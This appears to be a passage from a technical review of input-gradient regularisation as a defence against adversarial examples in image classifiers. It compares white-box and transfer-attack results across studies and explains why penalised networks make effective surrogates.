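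The Swin Transformers give cleaner evidence, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could compare the penalised network with an adversarially trained one. At the original images, the two networks had almost the same average gradient norm and average Hessian norm (the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives). The average ℓ2 gradient norm was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The average Hessian norm was 0.79 with the penalty, 0.75 with adversarial training and around a million with ordinary training. Both norms varied widely between images.

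An exact penalty on the gradient also reduced curvature, without the finite differences that Finlay and Oberman used. One possible reason is that the network was trained on randomly altered versions of each image. A loss with strong curvature could be flat at one version of an image, but would be unlikely to be flat at all of them.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained and penalised networks on 1,000 images, using five steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. They then measured the loss, gradient and curvature along a straight line from each original image to its attacked version. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss very close to the original, but further along the line the penalised network had the higher loss, and its gradient and curvature grew faster. The gradient grew substantially in both networks, so neither loss was close to linear across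 the budget.

This difference in curvature is consistent with the accuracy gap under AutoAttack, which was wider at 4/255 than at 1/255. Under 100 steps of PGD, the gap continued to grow with the budget but stayed below ten points up to 32/255. The penalised network kept at least about 10% accuracy at budgets below 12/255, on a task where random guessing gives 0.1%. Its protection therefore fades gradually, continuing past the budget for which the designer chose the penalty.

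In a ReLU network, the Jacobian changes when units switch on or off. Johnson and Rim show that one switch changes it by a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors. One describes how the input affects the unit, and the other describes how the unit affects the scores. A small perturbation crosses few switching points, so the Jacobian at the image still describes the network fairly well, but the changes add up as a larger perturbation crosses more of them.

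When Johnson and Rim removed the few directions their penalty uses from adversarial perturbations on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. Networks trained with the penalty matched networks trained against 40-step PGD for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length, and those trained against three-step PGD for perturbations of up to 2%. Beyond those limits they fell behind, which Johnson and Rim attribute to larger perturbations leaving the linear region.

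### Gradients away from the training images

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, state that penalising gradients only at the training images is ineffective against adversarial examples, but their experiments show a partial benefit. They trained three ReLU networks on MNIST with a penalty, weighted by λ, on the ℓ1 norm of each output's gradient, and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.3. Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 increased average accuracy under attack from 22.64% to 45.09% in one network, from 3.17% to 6.35% in another and from 13.66% to 29.92% in the third. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

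FGSM is a weak attack, so these figures probably overstate the protection. But a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel value by almost a third of its range, which is a hard test for a penalty that relies on a linear approximation, so the result is a poor guide to how the penalty would perform at smaller budgets.

Seck and colleagues then added FGSM examples to the training images and applied the penalty at both the original images and the examples. A function can be flat at two points and have a steep step between them, so they are wrong to reason that the output must be almost constant between an image and its nearby adversarial example if the gradient is close to zero at both. Adding the penalty to FGSM training raised the third network's accuracy under attack from 95.52% to 96.62%, but lowered the second network's from 98.67% to 97.80%. To save time, they penalised the gradient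 of the sum of the outputs instead of each output's gradient, so opposite gradients could cancel.

A second gap is between training and test images. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images. After about 50 epochs, the average gradient on training images no longer depended on image size, while on test images it varied with image size in the proportion their theory predicts for untrained networks. They suggest that a network tends to return to its initial gradients wherever training has not constrained it.

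These networks were trained either normally or against PGD, so the gap also occurs without gradient penalties. Stopping their training when the loss on test images was lowest made them less vulnerable but slightly less accurate on ordinary images. The gap still matters for gradient penalties, because a penalty can be nearly zero on the training set while the gradients on new images are large.

In the same experiments, gradients at ordinary test images were on average half as large as those at points between these images and their attacked versions. This difference suggests a reason to train on attacked images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it may also be why training against several PGD steps works better than training against one.

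Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, raise a different objection. They consider a penalty on the gradient of the correct class's score, ∇ₓf_y. It discourages the network from relying on unstable features for that class, but not from relying on them for other classes. They propose penalising

‖Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ₓfⱼ‖

instead, where fⱼ is the score for class j and pⱼ its predicted probability. This is an average over all the classes and does not depend on the label.

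They tested the idea on images containing an MNIST digit and a meaningless block, one above the other in random order. A good classifier would ignore the block. Their measure of the block's effect on the output was 3.657 with ordinary training, 3.461 with the class-score penalty and 2.259 with their own penalty. The class-score penalty made the network more robust, raising accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD from 0.00% to 21.14%, but only slightly reduced its dependence on the block.

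The objection applies less clearly to the usual penalty on the loss gradient, which for cross-entropy equals Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ₓfⱼ − ∇ₓf_y and so involves every class. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the average that Yang and colleagues penalise nearly equals that class's gradient, so their method can make a real difference only on images where the network is less certain. Another weakness is that adding the same function of the image to every class score can reduce their penalty without changing any prediction.

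Despite these objections, the penalised Swin Transformer came close to adversarial training without training on an attacked image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also applied the penalty at slightly different points by adding random noise of standard deviation 4/255 to the images, but ten more epochs of this training raised the network's robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%.

Smooth units probably explain part of the difference from the MNIST results, because they make the gradient at an image more informative about the loss nearby. But the MNIST experiments also used a much larger budget, smaller networks and far fewer training images. The ResNet-50 comparison supports the activation-function explanation, because it held the data, the budget and the rest of the architecture fixed.

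### Other norms and other kinds of change

In theory, an ℓ1 penalty protects against ℓ∞ attacks and an ℓ2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 either penalty protected against both kinds of attack. They attacked the networks with one-step and iterative methods for each norm, and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error. The attacks differed in strength, but as the gradient shrank, vulnerability fell in much the same way whichever penalty was used.

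They explain this by saying that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradients are nearly proportional, as would happen if the gradient entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar typical size. The explanation would fail for a network whose gradient is concentrated on a few pixels. The tests also used a much smaller budget than the usual 8/255.

Newer tests by Yang and colleagues support this, although the size of the benefit varied. On the digit-and-block images, the class-score penalty, measured in the ℓ2 norm, raised accuracy under ℓ2 PGD from 73.57% to 83.46% and also improved ℓ∞ accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gains against both attacks were small. Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD rose from 29.06% to 30.95% at 1/255 and from 4.35% to 5.16% at 3/255. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point, so a stronger penalty might have helped more.

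Sparse attacks, which change a few pixel values by a large amount, are harder for gradient regularisation to stop. If an attacker can change only one value, the largest first-order increase in the loss depends on the largest entry of the gradient. The gradients (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (1, 0, 0) have the same ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ1 penalty is the same for both, but a network with the second gradient is more vulnerable to an attack that changes one value. An ℓ2 penalty would be smaller for the first, because its ℓ2 norm is 0.68 rather than 1.

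The linear approximation is also least reliable for attacks that change individual pixel values by a large amount. Changing a value from black to white moves it about 32 times as far as a budget of 8/255 allows. The one-pixel attack by Lin and colleagues worked about equally well with and without their penalty on the gradient's direction. A patch attack, which replaces a whole region of the image, can change many values by this much at once.

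Rotating an image slightly can also turn black pixels white along every sharp edge, so the rotated image may lie far outside a small ℓ∞ budget. To first order, a very small rotation changes the loss by g · t times the angle, where t is the rate at which each pixel value changes as the image turns. A penalty on (g · t)², which is a special case of the structured penalty by Roth and colleagues, would target rotations directly. A general gradient penalty also limits g · t, but this limits the effect of a rotation only at angles small enough for the loss to stay close to linear.

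Finlay and Oberman measured robustness only in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, as did Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured it only in the ℓ∞ norm. These results are therefore not evidence of protection against patches or rotations. The same limit applies to adversarial training with a norm budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that such budgets cannot capture how images vary naturally, and proposes using a separate model of that variation to define the changes a classifier should withstand.

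Yang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on natural variation. They tested whether penalised networks rely on misleading cues. In one set of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so a network can use gender to predict hair colour and then fail on blond men. The class-score penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 49.90% to 82.66%. On bird pictures with misleading land or water backgrounds, the same kind of penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 58.18%.

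## What happens when the attack comes from another model?

A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and uses them against another, the target. A gradient-regularised network resists examples made on ordinary networks well, sometimes at perturbation budgets where PGD on its own gradients reduces its accuracy to almost zero. However, examples made on a gradient-regularised network usually fool other networks more often than examples made on an ordinary one.

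### Attacks brought to a regularised network

In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a small convolutional network in four ways on each of three sets of greyscale images: MNIST, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). One copy had no defence, one used defensive distillation, one was trained on a mix of ordinary images and FGSM examples with a perturbation size of 0.3, and one had a squared ℓ2 penalty on the input gradient. They made FGSM examples from each copy and tested all four copies on them, giving four white-box results and twelve transfer results per dataset.

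The penalised network was the most accurate of the four at large budgets when the adversarial examples came from the other copies. At budgets up to 0.3, the adversarially trained network was sometimes slightly better. The penalised network resisted the other copies' examples equally well when the attacker aimed for a specific wrong label, the next digit up. But it seemed vulnerable to examples made with its own gradients.

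The distilled network's results depended even more on which network was used to make the examples. On MNIST and notMNIST, its own FGSM gradients rounded to zero, so the attack left the images unchanged and fooled none of the networks. Examples made using the other copies fooled the distilled network about as often as they fooled the undefended one, or more often.

Several choices limit what these results can show about the penalty. The accuracy tests did not include PGD, and the images were simple. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, among values that kept at least 97% of the accuracy on ordinary validation images. This favours transfer robustness, and another λ might have done better under white-box attack. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes the same experiments as evidence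 of robustness to both white-box and transferred attacks. A penalised network can be less vulnerable to white-box attacks than an undefended one without being robust to them, but a one-step attack is a poor way to measure the difference.

Roth and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PGD in 2018. They trained convolutional networks with nine hidden layers in six ways: with no defence, with weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), on ordinary images mixed with either PGD or FGSM examples, with the ordinary squared gradient penalty, and with their structured penalty. This table gives their white-box results in per cent, using ten PGD steps and fairly small budgets for each dataset.

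| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM 32/255 | MNIST, PGD 32/255 | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, FGSM 4/255 | CIFAR-10, PGD 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4 | 89.1 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 32.4 | 17.0 |
| Weight decay | 99.4 | 88.2 | 59.8 | 84.3 | 26.5 | 11.0 |
| PGD examples | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 81.8 | 62.7 | 57.8 |
| FGSM examples | 99.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 82.1 | 61.6 | 54.0 |
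| Gradient penalty | 99.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 80.3 | 52.2 | 46.7 |
| Structured penalty | 99.5 | 94.9 | 89.5 | 80.5 | 53.3 | 47.2 |

At these budgets, both penalties protected against white-box attacks, though less than adversarial training did. The transfer tests used 40 PGD steps and the full test set. In the next two tables, each row is the network under attack and each column is the network used to generate the adversarial examples. Bold figures are white-box results.

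CIFAR-10, 8/255:

| Target | Undefended | Weight decay | PGD examples | FGSM examples | Gradient penalty | Structured penalty | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | **11.2** | 27.7 | 61.6 | 68.1 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 84.3 |
| Weight decay | 44.5 | **8.0** | 63.7 | 68.6 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 85.2 |
| PGD examples | 76.2 | 75.0 | **40.5** | 71.3 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 77.7 |
| FGSM examples | 75.9 | 74.0 | 60.3 | **13.2** | 62.9 | 63.8 | 81.2 |
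| Gradient penalty | 75.0 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 70.3 | **11.2** | 44.0 | 83.3 |
| Structured penalty | 74.3 | 67.8 | 65.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | **10.0** | 84.2 |

MNIST, 64/255:

| Target | Undefended | Weight decay | PGD examples | FGSM examples | Gradient penalty | Structured penalty | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | **0.6** | 30.3 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 31.5 | 38.1 | 99.4 |
| Weight decay | 80.6 | **0.4** | 84.0 | 88.4 | 26.4 | 46.7 | 99.4 |
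| PGD examples | 98.8 | 97.7 | **62.6** | 90.7 | 89.7 | 92.4 | 99.5 |
| FGSM examples | 98.0 | 93.7 | 76.8 | **38.6** | 81.8 | 84.0 | 99.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 96.3 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 96.4 | **9.3** | 79.5 | 99.4 |
| Structured penalty | 95.1 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 93.4 | 59.0 | **2.4** | 99.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the ordinary gradient penalty kept 75.0% accuracy on adversarial examples made using the undefended network, and the network trained on PGD examples kept 76.2%. When PGD used each network's own gradients, the gradient-penalty network's accuracy fell to 11.2%, the same as the undefended network's, while the PGD-trained network kept 40.5%. A tester who used only the undefended network as a surrogate would have rated the two defences as nearly equal.

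A network resists transferred examples partly because it differs from the network they were made on. The network with weight decay is a rough baseline for this effect, and it kept 44.5% accuracy on the undefended network's examples. The gradient penalty therefore seems to add about 30 points against that surrogate.

Gradient regularisation protects less against transferred examples when the surrogate has a similar defence. Examples from the network with the structured penalty reduced the accuracy of the network with the ordinary penalty to 44.0%, about halfway between its accuracy on the undefended network's examples and its white-box accuracy. An attacker who guesses that the target has a gradient penalty and trains a surrogate with one can therefore do much more damage. On MNIST at 64/255, the same change of surrogate lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 79.5%. At 32/255, hardly any examples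 transferred, and every network kept at least 94% accuracy on the others' examples.

Roth and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that gave the highest white-box accuracy without harming accuracy on ordinary images. This choice did not favour transfer robustness, but it kept the penalties fairly weak. The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 shows how far white-box and transfer results can differ, but a gradient penalty can achieve higher white-box accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's stronger penalty left about 41% at that budget, on a different network.

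Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, tested a combined penalty, J-SIGR, against attacks made on an adversarially trained surrogate. J-SIGR penalises the norm of the Jacobian across the whole image, but the loss gradient only at pixels that seem unimportant to the network. To find those pixels, it adds random noise to the image and computes the Jacobian at the noisy image. It then converts the result into an image-like map, much as JARN does, and selects the pixels whose values in the map are below a threshold.

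On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with J-SIGR kept 78.14% accuracy on adversarial examples generated from a PGD-trained ResNet-18. This is weak evidence of robustness because Liu and colleagues did not report an undefended network's accuracy on the same examples. In tests by Roth and colleagues, examples from a PGD-trained network transferred poorly to other networks, and even the undefended network kept 61.6% accuracy.

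Liu and colleagues also ran two query attacks on 200 images. ZOO uses the target's outputs to estimate its gradients, while the substitute attack uses them to train a surrogate model. Against the J-SIGR network, ZOO succeeded on 49.0% of the images and the substitute attack on 48.8%, compared with about 80% and 77% against the baseline network. J-SIGR helped, but these attacks still did far more damage than the examples from the PGD-trained network. That last comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues did not give budgets for the query attacks.

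Their white-box results are hard to use. For what appears to be the same ResNet-20, they give 57.6% accuracy under PGD in one table, but 53.7% under PGD and 57.6% under FGSM in another. They did not run AutoAttack.

### Attacks made on a regularised network

In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, FGSM examples generated from the gradient-penalised network fooled all the other networks about as well as they fooled that network. On SVHN, combining the gradient penalty with adversarial training gave the best robustness to white-box attacks and to examples from ordinary networks. But none of the networks, including the one with both defences, stayed robust to examples from a gradient-penalised network.

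They also compared which MNIST examples fooled each network at a budget of 0.4. Examples made on the adversarially trained network tended to fool either that network or the penalised one, but seldom both. This suggests that combining differently defended networks could resist transfer attacks. But examples made on the penalised network fooled all of them, so an attacker who used a penalised network to make examples could defeat such a combination.

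These examples may transfer because they change what the image shows. If an altered 3 looks like an 8, most classifiers will classify it as an 8. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this in a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 altered images, either MNIST digits or SVHN house numbers, without the original labels. The images came from the undefended, distilled and penalised networks, each of which had classified its images as the attacker's target digit.

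For MNIST they used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the pixels that most increase the target digit's probability. For SVHN they used many small steps of the targeted sign method. Participants named the two most plausible digits for each image, in order, or marked it as unrecognisable. The table gives the share of images for which people ranked the target digit first, and the share for which the network's mistake was "reasonable", meaning that people either found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit.

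| Network | MNIST, target most plausible | MNIST, reasonable mistake | SVHN, target most plausible | SVHN, reasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |

In written comments, participants described many of the penalised network's MNIST examples as fairly convincing, and the other networks' examples as ordinary digits with noise. But the study was small, and the differences in reasonable mistakes between the penalised and undefended networks fell just short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.08). It did not include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether convincing examples are specific to gradient penalties. Its networks were trained for only four epochs with a slightly different penalty, and its attacks differed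 from the one-step FGSM used in the transfer tests. Changes in visible content may explain some of the transfer, but the study did not measure how much.

The tables by Roth and colleagues show the same tendency with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the undefended network's accuracy was 27.8% and 26.5% on examples made using the two gradient-penalised networks, and 61.6% and 68.1% on examples made using the adversarially trained networks. Even the PGD-trained network did worse on examples from the penalised networks than on any others except its own.

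Roth and colleagues considered two explanations. Gradient penalties might lead PGD to stronger perturbations, or the penalised networks might be so similar to the undefended one that a transfer attack between them is nearly a white-box attack. They favoured the first explanation because similar networks should be vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, but the penalised networks kept about 75% accuracy on examples made against the undefended network.

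Their argument depends on attacks transferring about equally well in both directions between similar networks. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, found that transfer can be much weaker in one direction. They trained pairs of small MNIST networks with the same architecture and starting weights but different gradient sizes. When the gradient norms were 0.1 and 0.5, attacks transferred about 82% of the time in both directions. When the norms were 0.1 and 7.0, attacks made on the small-gradient network transferred 76.8% of the time, and those made on the large-gradient network only 14.3%. A penalised network could therefore resemble the undefended one and still resist attacks made on it.

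The weight decay results also count against the idea that gradient penalties produce unusually strong adversarial examples. In the CIFAR-10 table, examples from the network with weight decay reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 27.7%, as much as examples from the penalised networks did. Yet weight decay gave no protection against white-box PGD, so a network can be a good surrogate without being robust.

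Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tested surrogates on newer architectures. They trained the surrogates with several methods, keeping the penalties weak enough that accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 90%, and used PGD examples from each one to attack four ordinary networks. The table gives the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. A higher rate means a better surrogate.

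| Surrogate's training | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Input gradient penalty | 96.0% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 94.1% | 91.3% | 93.4% | 97.7% |

The effect was even larger on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Against VGG16 at 8/255, the success rate was 28.7% with an ordinary surrogate, 62.5% with one trained with an input gradient penalty and 68.5% with one trained with a Jacobian penalty. There were exceptions at smaller budgets, such as CIFAR-10 at 4/255, where the input gradient penalty lowered the success rate against DenseNet121 from 70.7% to 63.7%.

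Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights where small changes barely raise the loss, can also produce a good surrogate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it beat the input gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. Combining it with an input penalty generally worked better than either method alone, and the resulting attacks also succeeded against classifiers on three commercial platforms.

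These results leave little doubt that gradient-penalised networks can be good surrogates. Releasing such a network could therefore help attackers fool other classifiers, even if the network itself is more robust. The evidence for J-SIGR is less clear. When Liu and colleagues reversed their transfer test, the PGD-trained network kept 76.82% accuracy on examples from the J-SIGR network, but they did not compare this with its accuracy on examples from an ordinary surrogate.

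### Reducing transfer while leaving direct attacks open

The penalties so far reduce the size of one network's gradient. Adam and colleagues penalised the relationship between two networks' gradients instead, with the aim of making an example that fools one network fail on the other. Let f and g be the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct class. If an attacker takes a step of size ε against the gradient of f, the first-order change in g is

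−ε · (∇f · ∇g)

During training, the software alternates between reducing the ordinary loss of both networks and reducing the squared cosine between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. It also keeps the two gradients similar in length so that differences in size do not distort the transfer results.

The average cosine on MNIST test images fell from 0.209 to 0.002, while accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. Adam and colleagues then attacked 20 pairs of networks with many gradient-sign steps and a total budget of 1.0, large enough to turn a black pixel white. Each cell in the table gives the success rates for the two networks, or for the two directions of transfer.

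| Relationship in training | Direct attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0%, 98.1% | 26.8%, 31.1% |
| Perpendicular gradients | 95.1%, 94.6% | 11.7%, 13.3% |
| Opposite gradients | 86.9%, 85.9% | 43.5%, 48.7% |
| Parallel gradients | 86.3%, 88.3% | 72.0%, 74.1% |

Perpendicular gradients more than halved the success of transfer attacks but hardly affected direct ones. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, transfer success fell from between 4% and 5% to just over 2%, while direct attacks still succeeded 98.7% of the time. A test that used only examples from the partner network would show a clear improvement, even though an attacker with access to the target network's gradients could still fool it almost every time.

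Opposite gradients increased transfer. They should have blocked it even better, because to first order a step that lowers one network's confidence raises the other's. Adam and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the gradients were not exactly opposite, with an average cosine of about −0.9, and a long attack may move past the region where the gradient at the image is a useful guide. The second reason is plausible given such a large budget.

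Adam and colleagues propose using the two networks as a detector that flags an image when they disagree. But their own derivation implies that an attacker who knows both networks can get around perpendicular gradients by following the average of the two, which lowers both probabilities at half the usual rate. Doubling the perturbation makes up for the slower rate, at least to first order. They did not test this attack, so their results cover only an attacker who targets one network and hopes to fool the other.

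Other researchers have applied the idea to larger groups of networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) penalises the alignment of gradients between members of an ensemble, which classifies images by combining several networks. *TRS* (2021) adds a penalty that makes each member smoother, so that its gradients change less between an image and its attacked version. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several image filters to have different Jacobians. In its tests with 40 steps of PGD at 4/255, examples made on one filter rarely fooled another. These methods can hinder an attacker who does not know which network or filter is in use, but low transfer between networks or filters does not make any one of them robust.

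### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies test gradient-penalised classifiers under modern transfer attacks. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) comes closest, using a related penalty on neural ODEs, which replace a stack of layers with a differential equation. The penalty encourages nearby inputs to move closer together as the equation transforms them. On MNIST with perturbations of size 0.03, the penalised networks had 64.9% accuracy under direct PGD and 89.3% on PGD examples from an unpenalised network with the same architecture. At size 0.01, the figures were 94.7% and 97.0%. These networks were therefore also more accurate under transferred attacks than direct ones, but the test used simple images and standard attacks, and did not include a penalised surrogate.

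Most other recent work on defended networks and transfer concerns adversarial training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 models and found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transferred better than those made on standard ones. This seems to conflict with Roth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, in which examples from adversarially trained networks transferred poorly. Perturbation size may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues found that training with small perturbations improved a surrogate, while training with large ones made it worse.

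In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that robust networks with different architectures can share many adversarial examples, while two networks with the same architecture can share few if only one of them is robust. The four image classifiers they tested as robust targets were all adversarially trained, but the same may be true of networks trained with gradient penalties, since the penalised networks in the tests by Roth and colleagues were more vulnerable to each other's examples than to the undefended network's.

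Wang and colleagues also criticise the common practice of measuring transfer at a budget of 16/255, where an attack may succeed by damaging the image rather than by exploiting a weakness the networks share. They prefer 4/255. This criticism applies even more to the older MNIST experiments, whose budgets of 64/255 and above let the attacker change each pixel by a quarter of its range or more.

Many transfer attacks randomly resize the image at each step to make their examples less specific to the surrogate. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), this can weaken the attack when the surrogate is robust. If the same holds for gradient-penalised surrogates, tests that use random resizing could overestimate how well a target resists transfer attacks.

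## Why can white-box and transfer robustness come apart?

A transfer attack relies on the surrogate's gradient being similar to the target's. A defence can therefore stop transferred examples by making the target less sensitive in every direction, or by making its gradient point in a different direction from the surrogate's. Only the first also weakens a white-box attack, which uses the target's own gradient. Transfer also depends on the surrogate, because an attack on a surrogate with an uneven loss surface may find errors that no other network makes.

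### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, apply the linear approximation to two networks at once. Write g for the target's input gradient and ĝ for the surrogate's. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker who follows the surrogate moves the image by ε in the direction of ĝ. To first order, the target's loss then rises by

ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(angle between ĝ and g)

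A white-box attacker uses g itself, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. Since no cosine exceeds 1, a transferred example cannot raise the loss more than a white-box attack does, as long as the loss is close to linear. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of ĝ. To first order, the target's loss rises by ε times the sum of the target's gradient entries, each multiplied by the surrogate's sign for that entry. Suppose the surrogate's signs are (+, +, +) and ε is 0.1. The table gives this rise for three possible target gradients.

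| Target gradient | Transfer attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, −0.15, 0.05) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| (0.3, −0.6, 0.1) | −0.02 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the surrogate has the wrong sign for the second pixel value, so the transferred attack does less than half of the possible damage. Halving the gradient, as in the second row, halves the damage from both attacks. The third gradient is as long as the first but points in a different direction. The transferred example therefore lowers the target's loss, while a white-box attack does as much damage as in the first row.

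Demontis and colleagues define three measures. The first is the size of the target's gradient in the dual norm. The second is the alignment between the target's and the surrogate's gradients, which for ℓ2 attacks is the cosine of the angle between them. The third, which does not appear in the formula, is variability, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on other samples of the same kind of data. If the surrogate's loss has many local maxima that depend on the training sample, a PGD attack may stop at one that the target's loss does not have.

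Alignment is the same in both directions, but the gradient size in the formula is the target's, so the formula allows attacks to transfer more easily one way than the other. This fits what Adam and colleagues found when they trained pairs of MNIST networks with very different gradient norms. Attacks transferred much more often to the network with the larger gradient. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found the same kind of asymmetry between ordinary ImageNet networks. Iterative attacks made on a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, but attacks made on the VGG-13 fooled the DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. They concluded that similarity alone cannot explain transfer. They did not report gradient sizes, so the difference could come from the target's sensitivity, the surrogate's unevenness or both.

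### Tests on small models

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on images of the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST. They used several kinds of classifier, including linear models and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate images.

Within each kind of classifier, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. But gradient size did not reliably predict vulnerability across different kinds of classifier. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. This is a reason not to use gradient norms to compare the robustness of, for example, a ResNet and a Swin Transformer.

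Also as predicted, the error rate under transfer was closer to the error rate under white-box attack when the two models' gradients had a higher cosine similarity. Strongly regularised surrogates had less variable losses and on average produced examples that transferred better, even when the attacker trained the surrogates on only a fifth as many images.

These are easy cases for a first-order theory. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient everywhere, so gradient alignment at the original image determines nearly all of how well an attack transfers. The neural networks were tiny, and Demontis and colleagues regularised them with weight decay instead of a gradient penalty. In Roth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, weight decay made a larger network slightly less accurate under white-box attack, so it does not make every network more robust.

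### Reading the patterns in test results

If robustness to white-box and transferred attacks improves together, smaller gradients are the simplest explanation. If only transfer robustness improves, lower alignment is an obvious candidate. Adam and colleagues lowered alignment deliberately by making two networks' gradients perpendicular. Alignment depends on both the surrogate and the target, so an attacker can undo this protection by choosing a different surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly argues that a low attack success rate against a deepfake detector may reflect a poorly matched surrogate rather than a robust target.

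But accuracy can improve against transfer attacks alone even when alignment has not changed. The formula gives the rise in loss, while accuracy falls only when the loss rises enough to cause a misclassification. Suppose an image in the example above is misclassified once its loss rises by 0.03. With the original gradient, the transfer attack raises the loss by 0.04 and the white-box attack raises it by 0.1, so both succeed. Halving the gradient reduces these rises to 0.02 and 0.05, so only the white-box attack still succeeds. The penalty weakened both attacks equally, but measured accuracy would improve only against the transfer attack.

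This may explain much of Roth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result at 8/255, where the penalised network resisted examples made on the undefended network but was no more accurate than that network under white-box attack. The same kind of penalty had considerably raised white-box accuracy at 4/255, so it had reduced the target's sensitivity. Curvature probably widened the gap at the larger budget, because white-box PGD can follow the target's gradient as it grows away from the image, while a transferred perturbation is fixed in advance. Roth and colleagues did not report the cosines between their networks' gradients, which would help separate these effects from lower alignment.

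In the remaining pattern, transferred examples do more damage than a white-box attack, which cannot happen under the linear approximation. Either the loss curves enough that the surrogate's direction reaches a higher loss, or the white-box search has failed, for instance because the target's gradients round to zero. In both cases a better white-box attack exists, because a white-box attacker could use the transferred example too.

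Demontis and colleagues saw this reversal in some tests of data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the test image. They attribute it to the surrogate's loss, which is smoother than the target's and can therefore lead the attacker to a better maximum. They note that others have observed something similar with adversarial examples.

### Why smooth surrogates make better examples

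The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't affect first-order damage, so the formula doesn't directly explain why a gradient penalty should improve a surrogate. The penalty must either improve the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's or change what happens to the attack further from the image.

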